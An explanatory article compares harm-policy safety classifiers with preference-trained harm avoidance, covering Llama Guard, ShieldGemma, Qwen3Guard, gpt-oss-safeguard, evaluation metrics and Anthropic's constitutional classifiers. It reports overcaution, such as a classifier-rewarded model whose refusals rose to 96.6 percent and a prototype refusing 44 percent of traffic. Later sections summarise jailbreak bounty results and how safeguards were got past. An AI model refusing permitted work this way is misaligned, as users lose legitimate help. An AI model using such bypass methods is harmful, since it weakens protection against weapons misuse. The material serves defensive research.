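# Safety classifiers built from written harm policies, compared with harm avoidance learned from human preferences

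## What are the two ways of teaching a system what is harmful?

A chatbot is built on a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Without further training, such a model will often respond to a request for bomb instructions by providing them. Developers mostly use two methods to keep chatbots from helping people do harm. They can write down what counts as harmful and have a second model check each conversation against that description. Or they can show people pairs of answers, ask which one is better or less harmful, and train the chatbot towards the kind of answer people choose.

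The written approach starts from a harm policy, which defines what content the system may accept or produce. A harm policy usually divides harm into a list of categories, called a taxonomy. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the team behind the Qwen language models, has a fairly typical taxonomy of nine categories, including violence, self-harm and copyright violation. A category name alone does little to define what is prohibited, since "violence" could cover a war novel. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, therefore ask for guidelines as well as a taxonomy, to define what is and isn't allowed within each category.

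A safety classifier then applies the standard. It is a model that reads a prompt (what the user typed), a response (what the chatbot wrote back), or both, and outputs a verdict or a probability of harm. If it outputs a probability, someone has to choose a threshold above which the system blocks the exchange or handles it differently.

The other way starts from preference comparisons, each of which records which of two responses to the same prompt a rater judged better, or less harmful. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the two steps that follow. Developers first use many comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any response a score. They then adjust the chatbot so that high-scoring responses become more probable and low-scoring ones less so. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The system learns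 about harm from the pattern of raters' choices and never receives a list of harms.

Deployed systems commonly use both methods, so the question is which method should do which job. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes models that the company trains to respond safely and then surrounds with classifiers. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, the classifiers guard Claude, a chatbot that already declines some requests without them.

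### One question, two methods

Suppose a user asks, "Which household cleaners must never be mixed?" An accurate answer is both a safety warning and a list of ways to make a poisonous gas.

Anthropic discusses a very similar question in the document that describes Claude's character. The company imagines 1,000 different people sending the message "What common household chemicals can be combined to make a dangerous gas?" A few might mean harm, but most are probably curious or worried about safety, and the information is easy to find anyway. Anthropic therefore concludes that it is probably fine for Claude to name the combinations and explain the danger. Claude should be more hesitant if someone requests detailed step-by-step instructions for making dangerous gases at home, because that wording points much more clearly to harm, even though the chemistry is the same.

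A safety classifier compares the cleaners question with its categories of harm. Llama Guard, the classifier that Inan and colleagues built at Meta, has six categories, and two are close to the subject of this question. The weapons category covers instructions for making chemical weapons, but it concerns help with specific crimes. The self-harm category covers information about methods of self-harm, but the user has shown no sign of wanting that. On an ordinary reading, the question falls under neither, so the right output is the single word "safe". For the step-by-step request, the right output is more likely "unsafe", followed by the code of the category the request violates. The classifier can run again on the chatbot's answer, since a harmless question can still get a harmful reply.

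A classifier's actual output can still differ from the right one, because a classifier is a statistical model and a word such as "gas" may raise its score whatever the sentence means. The Qwen team tried to prevent such errors by training on matched pairs. For example, they paired the unsafe prompt "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake" so that the classifier would not learn to treat "make" as a warning sign.

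A preference-trained chatbot does no such check when the question arrives. Its answer depends on earlier training, in which raters compared answers to this question or, more likely, to similar ones. *AlignMerge* (2025), a study of how to combine several language models into one, includes answers that could serve as such a pair. One explains that bleach can give off chlorine when mixed with an acidic cleaner, and chloramine gases when mixed with an ammonia-based one. Another says it will focus on what to avoid, and mentions only that a toxic gas or irritating gases can form. A rater might choose the first because it is more informative, or the second because it is more careful. Many such choices train the reward model, which is then used to train the chatbot. When a user asks about cleaners, the chatbot produces the sort of answer that scored well in training. If raters tended to prefer a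 refusal or a redirection when somebody asked for instructions to do damage, it will probably also decline to give step-by-step instructions.

A classifier would presumably label both of the printed answers "safe", so the preference comparison records a difference that the classifier's verdict leaves out. But when a rater picks the less dangerous of two dangerous answers, the comparison records only which one the rater preferred, and doesn't show that the preferred answer is also unacceptable.

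### Storage, timing and output

Written rules and learned values differ in where the standard for harm is stored, when it is applied, and what the system outputs. People often treat these differences as one, contrasting written rules that check a finished answer with learned values that shape it, but real systems combine the three in most of the possible ways.

A standard of harm can be written in text that people can read, or stored in a model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Ordinary RLHF stores it in the weights. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) explains that when requirements change, for instance because of a new regulation on hate speech, developers have to collect new human judgements, retrain the reward model and run RLHF again.

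Many safety classifiers also learn what is harmful from examples, even though they begin with a written harm policy. OpenAI points out that a traditional classifier is not given the policy itself. People use the policy to label thousands of examples, and the classifier infers a boundary from the labels, so changing the policy has no effect until somebody retrains the classifier. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models instead take the policy as an input together with the content, so a developer who edits the policy can get new verdicts immediately. This takes more computing time, and OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate.

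A reward model can also take part of its standard from written text. Jiang and colleagues built one that takes a set of safety rules as input along with the conversation and returns a score between 0 and 1, so stricter rules can lower the score for the same answer. OpenAI teaches its main reasoning models its written safety policies directly during training, a method it calls deliberative alignment, so the policies are encoded in the chatbot's own weights.

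A classifier typically acts at run time, while somebody is using the system. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), for example, places a classifier called Jev in front of a language model. The simplest version blocks any prompt whose harm score reaches a threshold. A tiered version uses two thresholds, blocking prompts above the upper one and passing prompts below the lower one. For prompts in between, the language model writes an answer, and Jev scores the answer without seeing the prompt. A score of 0.50 or more blocks the answer.

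The same study shows that adding a run-time classifier can greatly change a system's behaviour compared with relying on the model's own training. The language model by itself refused 196 of 970 prompts. Jev gave 481 of the other 774 a score of at least 0.90, so an input gate set at that level would have stopped those 481. These figures alone do not show whether the model or Jev was right, because a model can answer a dangerous-looking prompt in a harmless way.

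Preference learning, for its part, normally acts during training. The reward model does its work before release, and the chatbot then answers without it.

A safety classifier can also be used to train a model, and a preference model can also be used to screen responses after deployment. The Qwen team used their classifier's verdict as a training reward. A response earned 1 if the classifier labelled both the model's reasoning and its final answer safe, and 0 otherwise. When the model answered without reasoning first, the share of responses that a separate classifier judged safe rose from 64.7 to 100 percent, but refusals also rose from 12.9 to 96.6 percent. The reward did not include helpfulness, so the model could easily earn it by refusing.

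A reward model can also filter outputs at run time. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains best-of-N sampling, in which the language model generates several answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) classes this among methods that steer behaviour without changing the language model's weights. For the cleaners question, the system might generate eight answers and show the one whose warnings score best.

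The third difference is that a classifier judges whether a single item is unsafe, while a reward model trained only on comparisons scores answers relative to each other. Best-of-N also shows this, because it always picks a winner, even if all eight answers are bad. An answer that scores 3 beats one that scores 1 for the same prompt, but adding 10 to every score wouldn't change the ranking, so no particular score marks the point where answers become acceptable.

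A graded score need not be relative. *FlexGuard* (2026) presents a classifier that rates risk from 0 to 100 against a written rubric, and suggests thresholds of 20 for strict enforcement, 40 for moderate and 60 for loose. An answer that scores 45 is unsafe under the strict and moderate settings but safe under the loose one, because the settings change how much risk is tolerated, not how the answer is scored.

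A classifier's output can also be turned into a graded reward, and a reward model's scores can be turned into decisions to accept or reject. *ThinkSafe* (2026) takes the probabilities that a classifier assigns to the words "safe" and "unsafe" and divides the first by the sum of the two, so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 give a training reward of 0.75. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) adds thresholds to a reward model so that it can reject every candidate. According to its mathematical analysis, ordinary best-of-N sampling becomes more likely to accept a bad answer on difficult prompts as the number of candidates grows, and the thresholds are meant to control that risk.

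*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) separates the score, which estimates how likely an answer is to be acceptable, from the rule that decides what to do with it. The rule might show the answer, refuse, generate another, ask a follow-up question or send the case to a human reviewer, depending on how bad each kind of mistake would be. An 80 percent chance that an answer is acceptable may be high enough for a question about stain removal but far too low for one about nerve agents. This works only if the scores are well calibrated, meaning that about 80 percent of the answers scored 0.8 turn out to be acceptable.

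### Counting the mistakes

To compare safety classifiers, researchers run them on examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless. A true positive is a harmful item that the classifier flags, and a false positive is a harmless item that it flags. Here are invented results for 1,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 80 true positives | 40 false positives | 120 |
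| Not flagged | 20 false negatives | 860 true negatives | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are in fact harmful: 80 out of 120, or 67 percent. Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier catches: 80 out of 100, or 80 percent. A classifier can get perfect recall by flagging everything, and it can often get high precision by flagging only the most blatant cases, so researchers like to have one number that punishes both tricks. The usual choice is F1, the harmonic mean of the two:

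F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example this gives about 0.73. Many papers multiply by 100 and would report 73.

The false positive rate has a different denominator from precision. It is the share of harmless exchanges that the classifier flags, here 40 out of 900, or 4.4 percent. Suppose only 10 exchanges in 1,000 are harmful, and the classifier keeps the same recall and false positive rate. It catches 8 harmful exchanges and flags about 44 harmless ones. Precision drops to roughly 15 percent and F1 to about 0.26, although the classifier has not changed. A high F1 on a test set with many harmful examples may therefore be a poor guide to how the classifier will perform on a service where nearly everyone asks harmless questions, such as ones about homework or cleaning products.

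F1 also depends on how the people who labelled the test set defined "harmful". The Qwen classifier has a middle label, "controversial", for content on which applications may reasonably differ. Its makers tested it twice, counting that label once as unsafe (strict) and once as safe (loose). On the prompts in the Aegis test set, the largest version scored 91.4 with the strict count and 76.0 with the loose one. On ToxicChat, whose labels are more permissive, it scored 68.9 with the strict count and 82.8 with the loose one. A low F1 can therefore mean that a classifier makes many mistakes, or that it follows a different harm policy from the people who labelled the test.

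Researchers usually test reward models differently, because preference comparisons don't label answers as harmful. They hold some comparisons out of training and count how often the reward model gives the higher score to the answer the rater chose.

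## How does a classifier apply a written list of harms?

Most open safety classifiers follow a design that Meta introduced with Llama Guard in December 2023. Llama Guard is a general language model that Meta trained to classify conversations under a harm policy included in its input. Developers could already screen a chatbot's conversations with tools built for moderating online comments, such as Google's Perspective API. In the Llama Guard paper, Inan and colleagues argued that these tools were poorly suited to chatbots because they didn't distinguish between a user asking for something and a chatbot providing it, and because each tool enforced a single fixed harm policy.

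### From a list to a score

Llama Guard's input has four parts: the guidelines, the type of task, the conversation and the output format.

The guidelines are a numbered list of harm categories and their descriptions, which can be specific. For example, when a person expresses an intention to harm themselves, any reply that doesn't link to health resources counts as a violation, even if it is supportive.

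The task is to judge either the user's messages or the chatbot's. One model does both, and only the wording of the instruction changes. The conversation comes next and can be one exchange or many. The output format requires the verdict first, then the codes of any violated categories on the next line. Each code is the letter O followed by the category's number in the list.

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. "Safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens for Llama Guard, so the probability that its first token is "unsafe" can serve as the probability of harm. To get a separate probability for each category of harm, a developer can run the classifier once per category, with only that category in the list.

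The model writes the category codes after the verdict. They are useful for sorting flagged messages, but they don't show how the model arrived at "unsafe".

### Training the model to use the list

Meta built Llama Guard on Llama 2 7B, the smallest Llama 2 model, to make it cheaper to run. The team collected 13,997 prompts with responses, trained the classifier on three quarters of them and kept the rest for testing. Training took 500 steps, or about one pass through the data.

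The prompts came from Anthropic's human preference data about harmlessness. Meta kept only the first user message of each conversation and had one of its own Llama models write new responses, some cooperative and some refusing. An in-house red team (experts whose usual job is to provoke a system into misbehaving) then labelled every prompt and response as safe or unsafe and assigned each a category.

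A safety classifier and a reward model can be trained on the same raw prompts, but they need different labels. A reward model needs comparisons between responses, whereas for its classifier, Meta asked its experts which rule, if any, a prompt or response broke.

The resulting data was uneven across categories. Criminal planning accounted for 3,915 of the prompts, while suicide and self-harm accounted for only 89, despite having one of the most delicate guidelines.

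A model trained with the same six categories every time could memorise them and ignore the list in its input. Meta tried to prevent this by altering some of the training examples. Suppose a user asks how to burn down a warehouse, and the experts have labelled the request as criminal planning. Training could include these versions:

| Categories in the list | Correct output |
|---|---|
| All six | Unsafe: criminal planning |
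| Sexual content and weapons removed | Unsafe: criminal planning |
| Criminal planning removed | Safe |

The request is identical each time, so a model can only get all three answers right by using the list. Removing categories that the request doesn't violate matters too, because if Meta had removed only violated ones, a shorter list would always have gone with the answer "safe", and the model could have learned to answer based on length. The team also shuffled the category numbers so that the model couldn't memorise what each number meant.

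Jiang and colleagues point out that this procedure trains Llama Guard on changes in only one direction. Removing a category can turn an unsafe example into a safe one, but the training never adds a category that makes a previously safe conversation unsafe. Llama Guard may therefore have learned to stop enforcing deleted rules better than it learned to enforce new ones. Jiang and colleagues train their own reward model on both kinds of change.

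On prompts from Meta's test set, Llama Guard had an F1 of 87.2, compared with 81.6 for GPT-4, which received no training for the task. GPT-4 caught more of the harmful prompts but was wrong more often when it flagged something. This was the most favourable comparison for Llama Guard because Meta's experts had labelled the test set under the same guidelines as the training data.

### One harm at a time

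Google's classifier, described in *ShieldGemma* (2024), checks one harm policy per query. Each query contains the conversation, the policy (for instance, a definition of hate speech), and a question about whether the content violates it. The classifier must begin its answer with "Yes" or "No". For the question about household cleaners, a system would use one query for dangerous content, another for harassment, and so on through six types of harm.

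ShieldGemma turns the probabilities of the two answers into a score:

score = (P(Yes)^(1/T) + α) / (P(Yes)^(1/T) + P(No)^(1/T) + 2α)

The Google team set T to 1 and α to 0 in its tests, so the score was the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Developers can make the classifier less confident by raising T or α, which moves the score towards 0.5.

The team can set a different threshold for each score. A children's education service might block profanity at 0.2, while a writing tool for novelists might not block it at all. To get a single verdict, the team takes the highest score, so one wrong score can be enough to flag a harmless message. If each of six queries had a false positive rate of 1 percent and the errors were independent, the combined rate would be nearly 6 percent.

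Google also relied much less on prompts written by people. Its Gemini model generated 100,000 examples from combinations of harm type, topic, use case and location, and further rounds added 20,000 that were more varied or more difficult. The team then added 14,000 examples from Anthropic's preference data, the same kind of source Meta had used.

People still decided the labels. Labelling all 134,000 examples would have been expensive, so the team selected 15,000, mostly ones to which an earlier Gemma model gave a probability of violation close to 0.5. It also included some with probabilities near 0 or 1, in case the model was wrong about those. Three raters judged each of the 15,000 examples, and the majority decided its label. The team also copied some examples that mentioned a group of people, changing the group but keeping the label, so that the classifier wouldn't treat the name of a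 nationality or religion as evidence of harm.

### A shared list

Meta and Google had each written their own taxonomy of harms, and MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks, tried to provide a common one. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes how the consortium's working group spent ten weeks drafting categories, writing prompts for them and revising the definitions when the prompts exposed problems. The group compared the result with 17 existing taxonomies and expected to update it often.

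Later versions of Llama Guard adopted these categories. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* model card lists 14 categories, 13 from MLCommons and one that Meta added for abuse of code interpreters, which are tools that let a chatbot run programs. The categories include child sexual exploitation, defamation, privacy, intellectual property and false information about how elections work.

Changing the list can change whether a response should be flagged. Suppose a chatbot tells a user it is fine to mix bleach with ammonia. The original six categories were mostly about crime, hate, sex and self-harm, and none of them clearly covered an honest but dangerous mistake. The newer "specialized advice" category does, because it includes responses that present dangerous activities or objects as safe.

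Some of the new categories also require knowledge that a classifier may not have. Defamation, for instance, covers statements that are verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation. A model with outdated or incomplete knowledge can't reliably tell whether an accusation is false. Meta acknowledges this problem for defamation, intellectual property and elections, and recommends more complex systems where those harms matter most.

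Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 93.9 and a false positive rate of 4.0 percent on Meta's internal English test of responses, labelled under the MLCommons categories. Llama Guard 2 had an F1 score of 87.7 and a false positive rate of 8.1 percent on the same test.

*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) argues for a shared list of harms because verdicts made under a private taxonomy can't be compared across systems. But developers who start from the same list can still end up with different classifiers if they adapt it. That project also had to adapt the standard. It merged the 12 hazards of a later MLCommons version into seven categories so that each would have enough training examples, and it widened the category for specialised advice.

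### A label for borderline content

A shared list of categories doesn't settle how strictly to enforce them. The Qwen team's "controversial" label leaves that choice to the application.

Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label comes from disagreements between classifiers, not directly from disagreements between people. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a set of 1.19 million training examples, many of them labelled by other Qwen models. The team split the examples into halves and trained a strict and a lenient classifier on each half by changing the proportion of safe to unsafe examples. Each pair then labelled the other half, and any example on which the two classifiers disagreed became "controversial". The report contradicts itself about which proportion makes a classifier stricter, but either way the label marks examples whose verdict would change with a modest change in the training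 mix. People will often disagree about these examples too, but that isn't guaranteed.

The middle label, "controversial", helped on test sets with different standards. A version of the 4-billion-parameter classifier without it had a single boundary between safe and unsafe, a compromise that suited neither test set especially well. That version had an F1 of 71.1 on ToxicChat, a set of real user messages to a chatbot, and 86.1 on the stricter Aegis set. With the middle label, the classifier scored 80.9 on ToxicChat when "controversial" counted as safe and 90.9 on Aegis when it counted as unsafe.

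The Qwen team also released a streaming version, which classifies each token as the chatbot writes it, so a system can stop a harmful answer partway through.

### More work before the verdict

Before giving a verdict, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models reason about how the supplied harm policy applies to the content. Llama Guard instead gives its verdict in the first token of its output.

The models are a public version of an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained that tool by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its judgements under a harm policy matched human experts' judgements. Since reasoning about every message would be slow, OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers to find content related to areas such as biology and self-harm, and Safety Reasoner examines only what they flag. Even so, in some launches before October 2025, safety reasoning used as much as 16 percent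 of the total computing power.

Researchers disagree about whether the earlier classifiers already allowed custom harm policies. Inan and colleagues adapted Llama Guard to other taxonomies by changing the list in its input. But *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of reasoning models, lists every version of Llama Guard and ShieldGemma as not supporting custom categories, and gpt-oss-safeguard as supporting them. *SafePyramid* (2026), which tests how well classifiers follow supplied harm policies, calls the idea of custom policies still poorly defined because existing systems use the policy text in different ways. A classifier can accept a new list without much training in how to follow one.

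Following several harm policies at once is difficult even for the reasoning models. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), gpt-oss-safeguard-120b classified only 46.3 percent of test items correctly under every policy it had received. Safety Reasoner scored 52.2 percent, and GPT-5, a much larger general model, scored 43.2 percent. One error makes the whole item wrong, so a model with five policies and an independent 86 percent chance of getting each one right would get all five right only 47 percent of the time.

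In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) attribute the weakness to the one-word verdict. A classifier trained only to predict "safe" or "unsafe" doesn't need to use the whole text if a few telltale words are usually enough. They revealed prompts to several classifiers a bit at a time and often saw the harm score jump to near certainty when a suspicious phrase appeared. For one request that mentioned credit card details, moving the phrase within the sentence could reverse the verdict.

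Their own classifier, LLaDA-Guard, compares how well each label accounts for the whole text:

score = log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe)

The system estimates these probabilities by hiding some of the words and measuring how well a language model can fill them in, once assuming the text is unsafe and once assuming it is safe. A positive score means the model fills in the words better when it assumes the text is unsafe. The stated probabilities were more reliable than Qwen3Guard's, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 8.75 percentage points, compared with 13.84. But in the method as described, the model's input includes a safe or unsafe label and no written harm categories, so it lacks the feature that made Llama Guard adjustable. The harm policy affects it only through the labels of the training examples.

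### Why the scores are hard to compare

Two test sets appear in many of these papers. ToxicChat has a single label for whether a message is toxic. OpenAI's moderation set has 1,680 texts labelled under eight categories. Here are recent F1 scores for models of moderate size:

| Classifier | Source of the score | ToxicChat | OpenAI moderation set |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Lek and colleagues | 54.0 | 79.1 |
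| Llama Guard 4 12B | Lek and colleagues | 51.2 | 73.7 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | Lek and colleagues | 68.3 | 78.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Lek and colleagues | 68.9 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, "controversial" counted as safe | *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | OpenAI | 79.9 | 82.9 |

These scores don't reliably rank the classifiers. Qwen3Guard is worst on the moderation set in one row and close to the best in another, and the main difference seems to be how the testers counted its middle label, "controversial". Lek and colleagues' figures for Qwen3Guard nearly match those the Qwen team got by counting the label as unsafe. LLaDA-Guard, with 77.6 and 75.1, beats Qwen3Guard on both tests if the label counts as unsafe, but loses on both if it counts as safe. *PGuard* (2026), which compares a new classifier with Qwen3Guard, also counts the label as unsafe. On the Chinese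 test set in *CHILLGuard* (2026), however, Qwen3Guard did far better when the label counted as unsafe. Its scores for individual harm categories were typically between 75 and 83, compared with 35 to 61 when the label counted as safe.

The Qwen team's own averages have the opposite problem, because they favor its model. For English prompts, the team reports an average of 90.0 for the 8B version of Qwen3Guard and 87.0 for the next best classifier, PolyGuard. But the team used the better of Qwen3Guard's two settings on each of the seven test sets, while the other classifiers had only one setting. With either setting used throughout, Qwen3Guard's published scores would average about 86, slightly below PolyGuard's. It would still lead comfortably on responses.

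OpenAI's scores depend on both the model and the policy text it was given. For the moderation set, OpenAI used its internal harm policies, and for ToxicChat it wrote a short prompt adapted from some of them. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports average F1 scores on tests of responses of 81.8 for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and 57.5 for ShieldGemma 9B. In those tests, gpt-oss-safeguard received the labelling standards that the YuFeng team had written for its own training data, while ShieldGemma received Google's definitions. The gap may therefore come partly from the definitions and partly from the models.

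Llama Guard's original taxonomy had no specific guidance on harassment or graphic violence, both of which OpenAI's moderation set labels. Inan and colleagues tested the effect of this mismatch by changing only the model's input. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Replacing Llama Guard's own list with OpenAI's categories raised its score only slightly, from 0.837 to 0.847. Adding a few examples of each category raised it to 0.872, above the 0.856 of OpenAI's own moderation tool. The examples presumably helped because they showed what OpenAI counted as belonging to each category, which a category name can't do.

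Test makers also disagree about what makes a prompt dangerous. The Qwen team suggests that some label a borderline question as safe because they expect the chatbot to handle it well, while others label it unsafe because they want to stop it before it reaches the chatbot. A question about which cleaners make a poisonous gas could reasonably get either label. The chatbot's response is easier to judge because the labeller can see whether it contains a warning or a recipe, and the Qwen team found that labels for responses were more consistent. *CourtGuard* (2026) adds that some datasets record whether an attack on a chatbot succeeded, rather than whether the content violates a harm policy. Its researchers reversed some labels after checking samples against the MLCommons and OpenAI definitions, but they stress that the original labels weren't necessarily wrong.

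Published results for the same model on a test set of the same name can differ widely. On ToxicChat, the largest ShieldGemma model has an F1 of 72.9 in Google's paper and 30.2 in Lek and colleagues' comparison. Google reported the F1 at the best threshold, while Lek and colleagues fixed the threshold at 0.5. Some other difference in how they ran the model must also have mattered, because the area under the curve, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell from 0.811 to 0.637. Llama Guard 3 scores 88.6 on a set of responses called SafeRLHF in Lek and colleagues' paper but 44.9 in *RealGuard* (2026). The two papers' scores are close on two other sets of responses, so the two teams probably prepared SafeRLHF differently.

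In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) relabelled 32,460 examples from nine datasets under a single taxonomy of 15 harms. Three language models from different companies labelled every example. The models disagreed about either the verdict or the categories on 12,327 examples (38 percent), and people settled those, so applying a common taxonomy still required a great deal of judgement.

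The researchers then tested existing classifiers before and after training them on part of the relabelled data. Before this training, the F1 scores for detecting unsafe content were 69.9 for Llama Guard 3, 75.6 for ShieldGemma 9B and 80.2 for Qwen3Guard 8B. After it, all three scored between 90.5 and 91.3. This is good evidence that much of the original gap came from differences in what the classifiers had learned to count as harmful, rather than in how capable the underlying models were.

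However, the near-tie held only on data from the same sources as the training examples. On ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation set, which the researchers kept out of training, Llama Guard 3 scored 66.1 and ShieldGemma 65.6, while Qwen3Guard fell to 36.9.

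## How are constitutional classifiers built, and how well do they hold?

Like Llama Guard, constitutional classifiers learn from labelled examples, but people don't have to label each one. Anthropic writes a list of allowed and disallowed content, and a language model uses it to generate examples that are already labelled. In January 2025, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic described the method and the first attempts to break it.

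Constitutional classifiers are designed to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a chatbot that get around its safeguards on nearly every question in some field. Anthropic worries most about these because making a chemical or biological weapon takes many steps. A person without scientific training would need detailed, correct help with nearly all of those steps, and couldn't easily tell when an answer was wrong.

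### Generating examples from the list

The classifier constitution has two parts, one for harmful content and one for harmless content. In the version that Anthropic published for chemical weapons, the harmful part covers acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering Schedule 1 chemicals, the group that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most strictly. It also covers ways around the controls on sensitive chemicals. The harmless part is much longer and includes school chemistry, the composition of cleaning products and the safe storage of everyday chemicals. It also includes harmful topics such as phishing, counterfeiting and planning an assassination, because this classifier is only supposed to catch chemical weapons.

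The question about which household cleaners must never be mixed therefore belongs in the harmless half. Even a request for step-by-step instructions may fall outside the harmful half, because chlorine and chloramine are not Schedule 1 chemicals. If so, Claude's own training would have to handle it.

The team turns the list into training data using a "helpful-only" model, which has learned to be helpful but not to avoid harm, because an ordinary chatbot would refuse to write many of the examples. The helpful-only model writes prompts for every category in both halves of the list, then harmful and harmless responses to them. It still refuses occasionally, and the team filters out those refusals because the classifier might otherwise learn from refusals labeled "harmful".

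The team then translates and paraphrases the examples and rewrites some in the style of known attacks. These changes keep the meaning and the label the same, which teaches the classifier not to rely on the wording. Finally, the team adds a fixed pool of ordinary harmless prompts and responses, which for the prototype came from data collected for preference learning.

The 2025 system has two classifiers. The input classifier reads the prompt and generates its verdict as the next word, much as Llama Guard does. The output classifier works token by token, like the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, and estimates at each token the probability that the complete response will be harmful.

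A system that has stopped a response can't take the decision back, so the highest estimate so far is what matters in use. Training on that highest estimate alone tends to be unstable, because only one token in each response then affects what the classifier learns. The team got around this by training on a mixture:

p(t) = (1 − ω) × estimate at token t + ω × highest estimate up to token t

At the start ω is 0, so every token counts separately. It rises to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

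The best classifiers started from a language model without any chatbot training. Starting from a model already trained to be harmless gave worse results, probably because what it had learned about harm interfered with learning the constitution's standard. For example, such a model might treat any discussion of explosives as harmful, while the constitution makes finer distinctions.

### Why the allowed content matters

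The team first limited how many harmless requests the system could refuse, then chose the pair of input and output thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits. On WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the guarded system could refuse at most 0.5 percentage points more of the longer conversations than Claude alone. The limit for single prompts was a false positive rate of 5 percent. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, refusals could rise by at most 5 percentage points.

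With limits like these, a classifier that confuses harmless chemistry with weapons chemistry also catches fewer attacks. Suppose one classifier gives a request about nerve agents a score of 0.9 and the question about cleaners 0.3. A threshold of 0.5 separates them. A classifier that has seen little harmless chemistry might give both 0.9. To avoid refusing the cleaners question, the team would have to raise the threshold above 0.9, which would also let the nerve agent request through.

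Anthropic tested the value of the constitution's harmless half by training classifiers without the examples generated from it, while keeping the pool of ordinary conversations. Including those examples improved robustness to attacks by over 40 percent. Leaving out any one of the harmless chemistry, the unrelated harms or the everyday topics also made the classifiers worse. The harmless half is also easy to extend. In early experiments, Anthropic reduced false positives by finding topics that a classifier blocked too often, adding them to the harmless half and retraining.

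### Attacks on the 2025 system

Anthropic first offered rewards of up to $15,000 to people who could break a prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours trying to get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No submitted attack worked on all ten, even when an answer counted as a success if it had half the detail of one from an unguarded model. But the prototype refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is far too much for a usable product.

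The improved version had a longer harmless half in its constitution, more training data, new thresholds, and classifiers built from a smaller model. In tests on chemical weapons, machine-generated attacks succeeded 86 percent of the time against Claude alone and 4.4 percent of the time with the classifiers. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7 percent. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. But they wrongly flagged 26 percent of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a science test written at about PhD level.

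The 86 percent figure may make Claude's own safety training look weaker than it is, because many of the attacks came from published work on beating chatbots that had no classifiers. Anthropic also tested a random sample of prompts from the reward programme, which succeeded about 16 percent of the time against a helpful-only model and about 14 percent against one with harmlessness training. Adding an input classifier cut the rate to 2 percent, and adding both input and output classifiers cut it to 0.5 percent. The starting rate was low, probably because many participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the safeguards. Still, both tests suggest that the classifiers added much more protection against determined attackers than the model's training did.

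For a week in February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons despite the improved classifiers. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours in total. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, and Anthropic judged one of their attacks to be universal. Anthropic points out that participants had an automatic grader to check the answers they got, which a real attacker wouldn't have, and that the company didn't repair the classifiers during the week.

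### Reading the whole exchange

In January 2026, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic published a redesigned system. Further testing had found attacks that the old pair of classifiers missed because neither classifier processed the prompt and response together, and a response can look harmless when read without its prompt.

The new "exchange classifier" reads the response together with the prompt and checks it repeatedly as Claude writes. It is the existing input classifier, which worked well in this role without special training. But it is larger than the old output classifier, so using it for responses too increased the computation required by 50 percent.

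To reduce the added computation, the team built a cascade. A smaller classifier, about a third of the size, checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the larger classifier, which decides whether to refuse. The smaller classifier can therefore raise many false alarms without annoying users, so the team set its threshold low enough to catch nearly all known attacks.

About 10 percent of traffic reached the second stage. Compared with running the large classifier on all traffic, the first stage used about 33 percent as much compute and the second about 10 percent, so the first stage accounted for some 77 percent of the total. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. However, the newer second-stage classifier on its own would have cut compute threefold, so a good part of the saving came from newer models and better engineering rather than from the cascade.

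### A probe inside the model

The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe. As a language model processes each token, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, which it normally uses once and discards. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm:

p(harm) = σ(w · a + b)

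Here a is the list of activations, w the weights, b a constant, and σ the function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The sum inside the brackets is called a logit. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent, and a negative logit gives a lower probability.

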